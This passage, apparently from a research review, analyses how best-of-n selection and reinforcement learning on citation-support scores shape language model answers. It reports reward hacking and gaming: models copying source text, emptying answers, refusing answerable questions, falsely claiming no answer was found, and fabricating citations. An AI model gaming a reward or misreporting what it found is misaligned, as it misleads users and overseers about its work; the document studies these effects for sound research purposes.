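1. **Claim counts.** The table should give the numbers of right, wrong and unverifiable claims per report, or at least of supported and unsupported citations. A percentage alone can favor a system that says very little.
2. **Failures and refusals.** Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models' citations but didn't score synthesis. Pixtral Large had a factual accuracy of 51.4% against 47.7% for GPT-5.4, but it produced a cited report for only 16.7% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 always did. Counting the failures as zero would lower Pixtral Large's figure to about 9%.
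3. **Research effort.** When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, accuracy fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy alone would therefore favor an agent that barely searches.
4. **Copy share.** None of the results above include it, so a reader may have to measure it on a sample of reports. Without it, a rise in citation accuracy could come entirely from copying.
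5. **Synthesis.** This should be a separate score with the judge model and report length beside it. DeepResearch Bench II poses the opposite problem, since Shi and colleagues note that it replaced the citation metric with one for how much of the expected information a report contains.

The reader should then take about 20 conclusions from each system's reports and check whether the evidence justifies them. The sample should include uncited conclusions, because an insight judge may reward them and a citation checker doesn't evaluate them.

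It is reasonable to call one system better than another if it does at least as well in every column. On *MiroEval*'s text tasks, OpenAI's agent made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than Manus, and scored almost 20 points higher for insight. These results favor OpenAI's agent, but a full comparison would also need both systems' failure rates, research effort and copy shares. The comparison with Kimi supports a narrower conclusion, because Kimi scored 5.5 points higher for insight but made three and a half times as many wrong claims.

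## Selecting the best of several answers by support score

Best-of-n selection is a more direct test of what a support score rewards than a comparison of finished systems, because the model, the question and the sources stay the same and only the choice among sampled answers changes. If the selected answers copy more from the sources than the average sampled answer does, selecting by the score caused the difference.

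### Two early systems

GopherCite, a DeepMind system, answers a question with a short claim and a word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had it sample up to 64 answers per question, working through the top Google results one page at a time, and used a scoring model to select the best. They trained the scoring model on about 33,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. It is given the question, the answer and the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it can't detect when a quotation is out of context.

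People then rated the chosen answers. On short factual questions, the share rated both plausible and supported by their quotation rose from 50.4% with one sample to 80.0% with the best of 64. On ELI5, a set of forum questions that ask for explanations, it rose from 36.4% to 57.9%. Each set had only about 120 questions, but both gains are well above the margin of error of about 7 points.

Training the judge on people's overall preferences probably kept it from choosing many well-supported non-answers, but some still got through. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a web page saying so. Raters marked the reply as supported but not plausible. In a version of GopherCite already trained with reinforcement learning, the share of plausible replies on ELI5 fell as the number of candidates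 grew.

A system can also use the judge's score to decide when to say "I don't know". When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on the factual questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that a single quotation can't support a claim that needs several pieces of evidence or an argument. A system that declines low-scoring questions may therefore decline many that require drawing a conclusion from the evidence.

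ALCE's test of selection was simpler. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers from ChatGPT and kept the one with the highest citation recall.

| Measure | ASQA, one answer | ASQA, best of 4 | ELI5, one answer | ELI5, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 73.6 | 84.8 | 51.1 | 69.3 |
| Citation precision | 72.5 | 81.6 | 50.0 | 67.8 |
| Correctness | 40.4 | 40.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Fluency | 66.6 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 56.1 |

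Citations improved a great deal, but correctness hardly changed. The jump in fluency on ASQA means little, because the fluency measure is sensitive to length and style, and Gao and colleagues use it mainly as a sanity check.

The rise in citation recall is overstated because the same checker was used to select the answers and to score them. On a random sample of ASQA questions, recall rose by 8.6 points when scored by the checker and by 4.6 when scored by human raters. On ELI5, the rises were 10.2 and 8.9 points. Most of the gain on ELI5 was therefore real, but only about half of the gain on ASQA was.

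ChatGPT's selected ASQA answers were as long as its ordinary ones. For four open models, the selected answers were 8% to 25% shorter, and citation recall was 18 to 31 points higher. Length varied a lot between runs, so the shortening is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the incentive to leave out sentences that might lower the score.

Neither test measured inference. ALCE's correctness measure checks whether an answer contains known short answers (on ASQA) or claims taken from a reference answer (on ELI5). An answer could lose the one sentence that contained an inference without lowering its correctness score.

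### How far selection can go before quality falls

Sampling more answers makes the choice more extreme. Suppose we rank all the answers a model might give by their score. With n samples, an answer that beats a share u of the others becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely to reach the reader. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones:

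K = log n − (n − 1) / n

K is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The formula assumes no ties, but support scores often tie because a short answer has only a few sentences to pass or fail. The real shift is therefore usually smaller.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality along the way. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let one large judge model stand in for the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then selected answers with a small judge and graded the winners with the large one. With d as the square root of K, the true gain followed

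gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the small judge's errors catch up. Quality peaks at d = α / (2β) and is back where it started at d = α / β. If α were three times β, the peak would come at about n = 25, and the whole gain would be gone at about n = 22,000. They chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

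The amount of data behind the judge also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and trained smaller judges on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. With M comparisons, the gain grew roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

so a developer who samples more answers soon needs a better-trained judge to benefit from them. More data helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling in this formula by only about 12%.

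More data of the same kind wouldn't remove a support checker's preference for copied sentences, because human labels show the same preference.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also analyse a simple case in which the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selection then raises quality by a fixed fraction of the rise in score:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

On that reading, noise accounts for about half of ALCE's gain on ASQA and an eighth of its gain on ELI5. Quality never falls in this model, however large n is. But quality was observed to fall, so the errors of real judges must behave differently, at least at extreme scores.

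The timing of that peak matters less for copying, because selection shifts any feature that correlates with the score, starting at n = 2. If copied sentences raise the score and conclusions lower it, the selected answers will contain more copied sentences and fewer conclusions well before overall quality peaks.

### Copying among answers to the same question

The most direct evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, who sampled eight answers per question from untrained models. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more had higher support scores, for all four models on all four question sets. Picking the highest-scoring of the eight answers raised the share of copied text in all 16 combinations of model and question set.

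They report the direction of these slopes. The copying equation gives an estimate of their size, because the slope at fixed pass rates equals the gap s_c − s_a. The table shows that gap in percentage points, as scored by Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, for the three models other than Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | ASQA | RAGTruth | ClapNQ | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.1 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
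| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 23.0 |

On ELI5, an answer that copies half of its sentences should score about 10 points higher than one that copies none. This estimate pools all the questions in the set, so it could overstate the difference between answers to the same question if models copy more when the question is easy.

A normal approximation shows how much copying selection would add. Let e(n) be the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, r the correlation between support score and the share of copied sentences, and σ the standard deviation of that share among answers to one question. Then

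added copying = r × σ × e(n)

With n = 16, the winner's score lies about 1.77 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.3 and σ is 15 points, the winner copies about 8 points more than the average answer (0.3 × 15 × 1.77).

| n | Winner's score, in standard deviations above average | Added copying, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.9 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 10.5 |

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible for ELI5 but high for the other sets. The correlation equals the slope times σ, divided by the standard deviation of the score. If that standard deviation is 10 points among answers to one question, a slope of 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.3. The slope of about 0.12 for most models on ASQA gives a correlation of 0.18 and about 5 points of added copying at n = 16. Qwen3.5-9B's slope on ClapNQ gives about 1 point. Ties would shrink all these figures, especially at large n, where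 many answers may have a perfect score.

### What happens to the conclusion

None of these studies has counted valid new inferences before and after selection. A calculation using the water plant example suggests that the checker's strictness would matter more than the number of answers sampled.

Suppose each sampled answer restates the two documents and has an even chance of also saying that the filters are the most likely cause of the fall in lead. Suppose also that a strict checker always rejects this conclusion and accepts every other sentence. Any answer that only restates the documents then scores higher than any answer that draws the conclusion. The resident sees the conclusion only if all n samples contain it, which happens 6% of the time with n = 4 and almost never with n = 16.

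If the checker accepts the conclusion 70% of the time, the effect is much smaller. Whether n is 4 or 16, the winner nearly always has a perfect score, and 41% of the answers with perfect scores contain the conclusion (0.35 out of 0.85). This is lower than the half of the original answers that contained it, but raising n hardly reduces it further.

A real test would need no training. A developer could sample 16 answers to each of 100 questions that call for a conclusion, have people mark which answers contain a valid one, and compare the winners with the rest. The same 16 answers serve for every smaller n. After ranking them from the lowest score to the highest, with ties in random order, the answer in place i wins a random draw of n with probability

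C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(16, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding these probabilities over the answers with a valid conclusion shows how often the reader would get one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also estimated their results for intermediate values of n from a single pool of samples.

### Fine-tuning on the best of ten

Developers can also train a model to imitate the selected answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions. The researchers used VeriScore to pick the answer with the highest precision for each question, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, partly because the model said less, and the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

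A judge model preferred the new answers to the old ones 51.0% of the time, so the shorter answers weren't clearly worse for readers. On FAVA, a set of questions that need facts from several sources, the judge had almost no preference even though supported claims fell by 40%.

The researchers also prompted the model with two handwritten examples to reason at length before answering, and the fine-tuning taught it that format too. Either the examples or the new format could have shortened the answers. Fine-tuning on one of the ten answers chosen at random would have separated these effects from the effect of selection, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. The result is evidence that selecting for precision can make answers thinner, but it doesn't bear on copying because the model answered from memory and had no sources to copy.

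### Other ways to choose

The simplest precaution is to keep n small. This protects against the fall in quality at extreme scores, but it doesn't reduce the copying added per unit of score gained. In the normal approximation, n = 4 gives 58% of the score gain of n = 16 and also 58% of the added copying.

Adjusting the score for copying does improve the exchange. A developer can estimate the slope b from several answers to the same questions and select on

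adjusted score = support score − b × (answer's copied share − average copied share for that question)

In the example with a correlation of 0.3, this adjustment removes the added copying on average and keeps 95% of the gain in support score. Part of the small loss is real, since copied sentences are more reliable. The adjustment does not correct for close paraphrase, and it makes no sense for questions that a quotation answers. Comparing only candidates with similar length and copied share has much the same effect, but leaves fewer candidates.

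Matching answers on copying works less well when the chosen answers are used to train a model. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with direct preference optimization on pairs of answers ranked by support score. The share of copied text in its ASQA answers rose from 38.8% to 53.4%. When the pairs were matched on copying, the share still rose to 44.9%, perhaps because the better-supported answer stays closer to the sources in ways a five-word match doesn't detect.

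Length matching has had similar results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* ran a further round of training on pairs of answers whose lengths were within 10% of each other. Supported claims recovered to 25.7 per answer, but the judge now preferred the new answers only 37.8% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found that correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

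Another approach is to choose for correctness first and support second. The system drops the answers that don't address the question, then picks the best supported of the rest. Live questions have no answer key, so the first step needs either a judge model with written criteria or a majority vote among the sampled conclusions. Suppose that of 16 answers to the resident, eight only restate the documents, seven name the filters as the most likely cause and one says the water is safe. The system would drop the eight, choose the filter conclusion and use the support score to pick whichever of the seven reports the lead readings most accurately. The first step should also keep any answer explaining that the documents don't settle the matter. However, the majority can be wrong, and a judge model's score is also imperfect, so the system can over-select on it too. None of the studies here tests this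 order on questions that need inference.

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a system can often check parts of an answer but not the whole. The method lists the claims in all the candidate answers and records whether each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or doesn't mention it. It then uses a limited budget for the checks most likely to change the winner. Ideally, the value of a check is the expected quality of the best candidate after the check, minus the expected quality of the best candidate now.

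Checking the lead readings doesn't help the resident if every candidate answer reports them, because the result can't change which answer is chosen. It is more useful to check whether the plant switched wells that spring. Suppose a restating answer is worth 0.6, and the causal answer is worth 0.9 if the well stayed the same and 0.1 if it changed. With a 60% chance that it stayed the same, the causal answer is worth 0.58 on average, so the system would choose the restatement. After a reliable check, it would choose the causal answer 60% of the time and the restatement otherwise, for an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. The check is therefore worth 0.78 − 0.6 = 0.18. If it confirms that the well stayed the same, the candidates that rely on that premise gain and those that omit it don't, whereas a plain average favors those that omit it.

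Zhang and colleagues tested this on questions about medical images, not on cited answers, with 16 candidates per question. It correctly answered some questions that a majority vote got wrong, but only when the evidence was reliable and favored one leading candidate over the others. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 38% of the questions had no correct answer among the 16. No selection rule can answer those questions correctly, and none can give the resident a conclusion that the model never wrote.

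## Training a model on support scores

Unlike selection, training changes what a model writes, so a slight advantage for copied sentences can build up over hundreds of updates. In the most direct test of this, published in October 2026, Pham and colleagues trained the same model on the support score in several ways and tracked copying, length and refusals as the score rose.

### Five training runs on one model

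The model was Qwen3.5-9B. For the GRPO runs, Pham and colleagues used 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, sampled eight answers to each, and took the reward from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. They prompted the model to answer "in your own words". They then tested the model on 948 ASQA questions. These are ambiguous, so each has several correct short answers, and exact match is the share of those answers that a response contains. All figures except length are percentages.

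| Training | Support score | Copied text | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
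| DPO, pairs matched on copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the score close to its maximum by training the model to copy about one sentence per question. After training, 81% of its answers contained no authored sentence, up from 15%. The answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and the share of copied text passed 70% by the midpoint. The short answers still contained about three fifths as many of the expected facts in less than a fifth of the words. A reader who wanted one quick fact might not mind, but one who needed all the answers to an ambiguous question would lose a lot.

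The same training made Llama-3.1-8B fail in a different way. Its share of copied text fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, but its answers shrank to about eight words, and the most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The answers scored 99.8 on support and 0.5 on exact match.

A KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting behaviour, prevented the collapse of Qwen3.5-9B. Copying stayed where it was, but refusals more than doubled, vacuous sentences became more common and answers lost 18% of their length. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model writes an answer y with a probability proportional to

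(probability before training) × exp(R(y) / β)

With β at 0.04, as in this run, an answer with a perfect score gains a factor of exp(0.1 / 0.04), or about 12, over one that scores 0.9. Doubling β cuts the factor to 3.5. At any β, a perfect score gains the same amount whether it comes from copying or careful writing, so raising β to strengthen the penalty shrinks the real improvement along with the shortcuts.

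The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied text from the score. Pham and colleagues set λ to 0.071, the support gap between this model's copied and authored sentences on the training questions, so that copying would no longer raise the score. Copying fell, but the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. Refusals contain no copied text, so they avoid the penalty. The average score was 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of them. In one refusal, the model wrote that the passages didn't explain what Linux is, although one of them did. Across four models and five question sets, a judge model found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of refusals by models trained with the copy penalty.

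DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, did less damage. It raised the support score more than GRPO with a KL penalty did, with the same exact match and hardly any refusals, but it copied more. It was the best of these runs for a developer who doesn't mind copying. Matching the answers in each pair on how much they copied kept exact match closer to its starting level but lost over half of the gain in support.

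Pham and colleagues also had two judge models compare whole answers across all four models and five question sets, with instructions to treat quoting as neither a merit nor a fault. Answers from models trained using GRPO with a KL penalty won 44% and 43% of comparisons with the untrained models' answers, counting a tie as half a win. With the copy penalty added, they won 35% and 31%. Training had raised the support scores, but the judges did not prefer the resulting answers.

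### One weight for the whole answer

GRPO makes the problem worse because it scores an answer as a whole and gives every word the same weight. In an example adapted from Pham and colleagues, GRPO samples only two answers to the resident's question about the water plant, and a strict checker scores them.

| Answer | Sentence | Kind | Checker | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The water plant replaced its filters in March." | Copied | Pass | +1 |
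| A | "The February figure was 13 parts per billion." | Authored | Pass | +1 |
| A | "Lead was lower in April than in February." | Authored | Pass | +1 |
| B | "By April, lead was down to 4 parts per billion." | Authored | Pass | −1 |
| B | "That is a fall of about 69% since February." | Authored | Pass | −1 |
| B | "The new filters are the likeliest cause." | Authored | Fail | −1 |

Answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 2/3. Their mean is 0.833 and their standard deviation is 0.167, so their weights are +1 and −1. Training makes the copied sentence in answer A more probable, and makes the correct calculation and the conclusion the resident asked for in answer B less probable. If the model leaves that conclusion out, answer B also scores 1, so both answers have a weight of 0 and training no longer makes the calculation less probable.

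To see how often this happens, Pham and colleagues worked out whether GRPO would make each sentence in the four untrained models' answers more or less likely. "Grounded" here means authored, supported by the passages and not vacuous.

| Kind of sentence | Number | Pushed up | Pushed down | Not moved | Pushed up, among those moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 38,106 | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% | 72.0% |
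| Grounded | 72,765 | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% | 75.5% |
| Vacuous | 21,344 | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Authored, unsupported | 18,011 | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% | 20.7% |

GRPO clearly distinguishes unsupported sentences from the rest, but it barely distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones. It makes half of the copied sentences neither more nor less likely, because the answers containing them get the average score for their question.

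Training increases copying even though grounded sentences do slightly better than copied ones here, probably because a model that tries to write a grounded sentence sometimes produces a vacuous or unsupported one. Across the three authored rows, weighted by their counts, 61% of the moved sentences were pushed up, compared with 72% of the moved copied sentences. These figures count only the direction of each push, not its size, and they describe models before training, so they explain the start of the drift better than its later course.

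Scoring each sentence separately doesn't remove the incentive. Pham and colleagues trained all four models with a reward that compared each sentence's support with that of every other sentence sampled for the question. The models still copied more than before on all five question sets. GRPO's whole-answer weight adds to the problem, but the underlying cause is that copied sentences earn credit more reliably. (Authored-sentence credit, the repair they propose, withholds credit from copied sentences altogether.)

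### Earlier training on entailment and citations

Researchers had seen milder versions of these effects in summarization. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, warned that a reward for entailment alone could produce summaries that copy more or say less. They trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from the XSum collection. Its reward was

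(1 − α) × (entailment reward) + α × (reward for staying close to the original model)

where the entailment reward is the log-probability, according to a checker, that the article entails the whole summary.

| Measure | Before training | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the checker accepts | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Words per summary | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Summary words also found in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
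| Human raters: supported by the article | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Human raters: contains the important information | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |

The summaries became shorter and used more of the article's words, as warned, but human raters thought they were much better. The checker's score rose 31 points and human judgments of support rose 29, so most of the gain seems real. The raters judged only 100 articles, with three ratings each, but these differences are too large to be noise.

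The result was probably good partly because the original model invented so much. Fewer than three in ten of its summaries had full support, so shortening them often removed inventions. Qwen3.5-9B began with a support score of 87, which left less real error to remove. A one-sentence summary also doesn't need a conclusion that the article lacks, so the raters had no missing reasoning to notice. The version with the stronger pull towards the original model kept its summaries longer but lost over half of the gain in human-rated support, although Roit and colleagues also changed the sampling randomness between the two versions.

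Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, added a reward for correctness. They first taught LLaMA-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's answers with citations, then trained it on about 3,000 questions. The reward adds 0.2 for each expected piece of information in the answer, each sentence that its citations support and each citation that helps. It subtracts 0.2 for each missing piece of information, unsupported sentence or unhelpful citation.

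Because this reward is a sum, not an average, an extra sentence raises the expected reward whenever it is more likely than not to pass, however well the answer already scores. This removes most of the incentive to stop early. The correctness term also penalizes answers with no substance.

Citation scores rose across the trained versions, and correctness generally held steady or improved. Rewards attached to individual sentences and citations worked better than a single reward for the whole answer on almost every measure. With reinforcement learning alone, however, correctness didn't rise on ELI5, the question set that asks for explanations. Huang and colleagues needed a list of expected facts for every training question, and an answer gets no credit for a sound conclusion that the list's writers didn't foresee. They measured correctness and citations but not copying, so some of the gain in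 citation scores may come from copying.

### Evidence that complicates the picture

The collapse of Qwen3.5-9B under plain GRPO is an extreme case, because developers usually include a KL penalty. The table shows Pham and colleagues' results for four models trained with that penalty. The figures before and after training are averages over five question sets, three of which were not used in training.

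| Model | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words per answer | Copied text | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% to 3.9% | 2.17 to 2.03 | 97 to 83 | 28% to 27% | 5% to 23% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% to 3.1% | 2.16 to 1.59 | 104 to 59 | 30% to 23% | 5% to 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% to 12.5% | 1.06 to 1.10 | 50 to 49 | 38% to 41% | 5% to 4% |
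| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% to 16.7% | 0.93 to 0.89 | 53 to 51 | 40% to 49% | 4% to 3% |

The two Llama models hardly shortened their answers and refused no more often. The sentences they didn't copy became about a third more reliable, and they wrote about as many supported ones as before. For many uses, that improvement would justify some extra copying, at least with Llama-3.1-8B, where copying rose by only three points.

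The reward for individual sentences did even better on Qwen3.5-4B. Answers grew from 104 to 108 words, the share of unsupported authored sentences fell from 7.0% to 4.5%, and refusals and vacuous sentences became rarer, but copying rose by three points. Training on support therefore doesn't always shorten answers or empty them of content.

The Qwen models' refusals are harder to judge. With the KL penalty, these two models declined 44% to 76% of the questions in ELI5 and ExpertQA, the sets where a good answer most needs explanation. Many of the refusals were correct, even though they look like avoidance of difficult questions. A judge model found that the passages didn't contain the answer in 79% of all refusals by KL-trained models.

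All of this evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and from training on only two question sets. Pham and colleagues ran each of these training methods once per model, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. They also didn't count valid new inferences before and after training. The experiments show directly that support training can increase copying, vacuous answers and refusals, but the loss of reasoning is only inferred from those changes.

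A reward can also push a model to answer too much. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes Ground-GRPO, a method that rewards correct answers, good citations and appropriate refusals. A statement containing an expected answer earns 0.5. A correct citation adds 0.5 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.5, so a correct answer with a bad citation earns nothing.

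Without the penalty for bad citations, the models answered nearly every question, including those the documents couldn't answer. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with lists as answers, only 29.5% of the questions were answerable, and Qwen3-8B's score for refusing the right questions fell from 68.0 to 22.8. Qwen3-4B changed much less, probably because its standard version already answered at least 98% of questions with the penalty in place. The finding therefore rests mainly on Qwen3-8B, but it shows that penalizing bad citations can keep a model from answering questions its documents can't answer.

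Sim and colleagues also saw signs of excessive caution. When they applied Ground-GRPO to models that had already learned from GPT-4's answers, correctness fell by 6.2% on average. They suggest that the strict reward may lead a model to give one or two safe answers when the documents contain more, although small formatting differences could also have lowered the scores. In one case, a model asked about football's top goalscorer compared the records in its private reasoning and settled on Josef Bican, with 805 goals, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer in the search results. A support score based only on the final text would be the same for a model that gave this reply because it had found nothing.

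### Five factuality methods on common tests

Similar rewards exist for models that answer from memory, where there are no sources to copy. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction of five such training methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested the resulting models on two sets of questions with short answers and two with long answers. FLAME and FactAlign train the model on fixed sets of rated answers, while KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for 490 biographies, scored with VeriScore.

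| Method | Supported claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

Across all four tests, only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's precision on relevant claims, which means little because its biographies were about three words long. FAITH had learned from short quiz answers and replied to requests for biographies just as briefly. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20, which was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23. FactGRPO also lost about 18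 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and FAITH lost about 25.

Amatya and colleagues accused FactGRPO, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, of reward hacking because 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. The reward did rise with the number of irrelevant claims in an answer, so there was an incentive to add them. But the evidence that training caused the problem is weak. Across the methods that wrote full biographies, the share containing such claims ranged from 36% to 46%, with FactGRPO at the bottom. FactGRPO also had fewer irrelevant claims per biography than the untrained model (1.1 versus 1.4), calculated by subtracting relevant supported claims from all supported claims.

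FactGRPO's average reward also barely rose during training, from 0.704 to 0.718. It should have risen more if the model was exploiting it. Amatya and colleagues trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Longer training might produce the published gains, more irrelevant claims, or both.

In their KnowRL runs, the refusal rate depended heavily on the training setup, even though the reward stayed the same. KnowRL's reward scores a refusal higher than a wrong answer. With the settings in the KnowRL paper, which include a preliminary stage of supervised training, the model refused about 0.2% of questions. Without that stage, it ended up refusing 97%. With the stage included but the higher learning rate from the released code, it refused 98%.

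### Rewarding citations that nobody checks

A reward that only counts citations has the opposite weakness, because an invented reference raises the score as much as a real one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether ordinary training has already led models to invent references. The study used 900 questions about law, science and medicine and twelve publicly available checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Naboulsi registered the predictions and most of the analysis before querying any model.

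The models had no sources and had to cite from memory. When the prompt asked for citations, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in models that had gone through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the raw models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%.

Several checks support the main finding. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations produced 28 points less fabrication in post-trained models, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. The difference was 41.5 points with three more checkpoints, and 33.5 points on the original twelve under the registered scoring procedure, which Naboulsi later corrected because it had accepted some fake citations as real. The fall in the raw models is less certain because they seldom cited anything, and the only raw model among the three added checkpoints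 fabricated more when asked for citations.

The registered prediction about training stages failed. Naboulsi had divided the questions into those with well-known sources, those with real but obscure sources, and those with no correct source. If training rewards the appearance of evidence, fabrication should rise fastest on questions with obscure sources, which the model is unlikely to remember. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, but not significantly faster than on questions with well-known sources. With fifteen checkpoints, the estimated rise was slightly slower on the obscure-source questions.

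The timing also counts against a simple reward-hacking explanation. Most of the rise had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Later stages that optimize a preference or reward added much less.

Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results. A post-trained model is more likely to supply the two citations it was asked for, and each one is another chance to invent something. If 40% of a model's citations are fake, independently of one another, the chance that an answer contains a fake rises from 40% with one citation to 64% with two. Adjusting for the number of citations shrank the effect considerably but did not eliminate it.

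Naboulsi built an evaluator that didn't check sources and used only surface features, such as the number and format of citations. It still preferred the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs, and in 79% of pairs where the two answers' citation counts differed by no more than one.

Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven" to whether fake citations are reward hacking, because the study never changed a training reward. An experiment that would settle this would train two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one for every citation and the other only for citations that a checker had confirmed. It would then compare how often each copy invents a source.

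## Changing the reward so that copying stops paying

A penalty on copied text led Qwen3.5-9B to refuse most questions, so other fixes change what the model is rewarded for. One adds reward terms for relevance and detail, another rewards only sentences the model wrote itself, and a third scores answers against written criteria that change during training.

### Adding relevance and detail

In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by writing that Wildes is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could explain immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and much detail, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

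The researchers designed a reward to stop this. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, it is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, though each further claim adds less than the one before. For the third, the untrained model writes its own answer to the question, then judges whether that answer or the one being scored is better. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

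They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward, starting from the version they had fine-tuned on the best of ten answers. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
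| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

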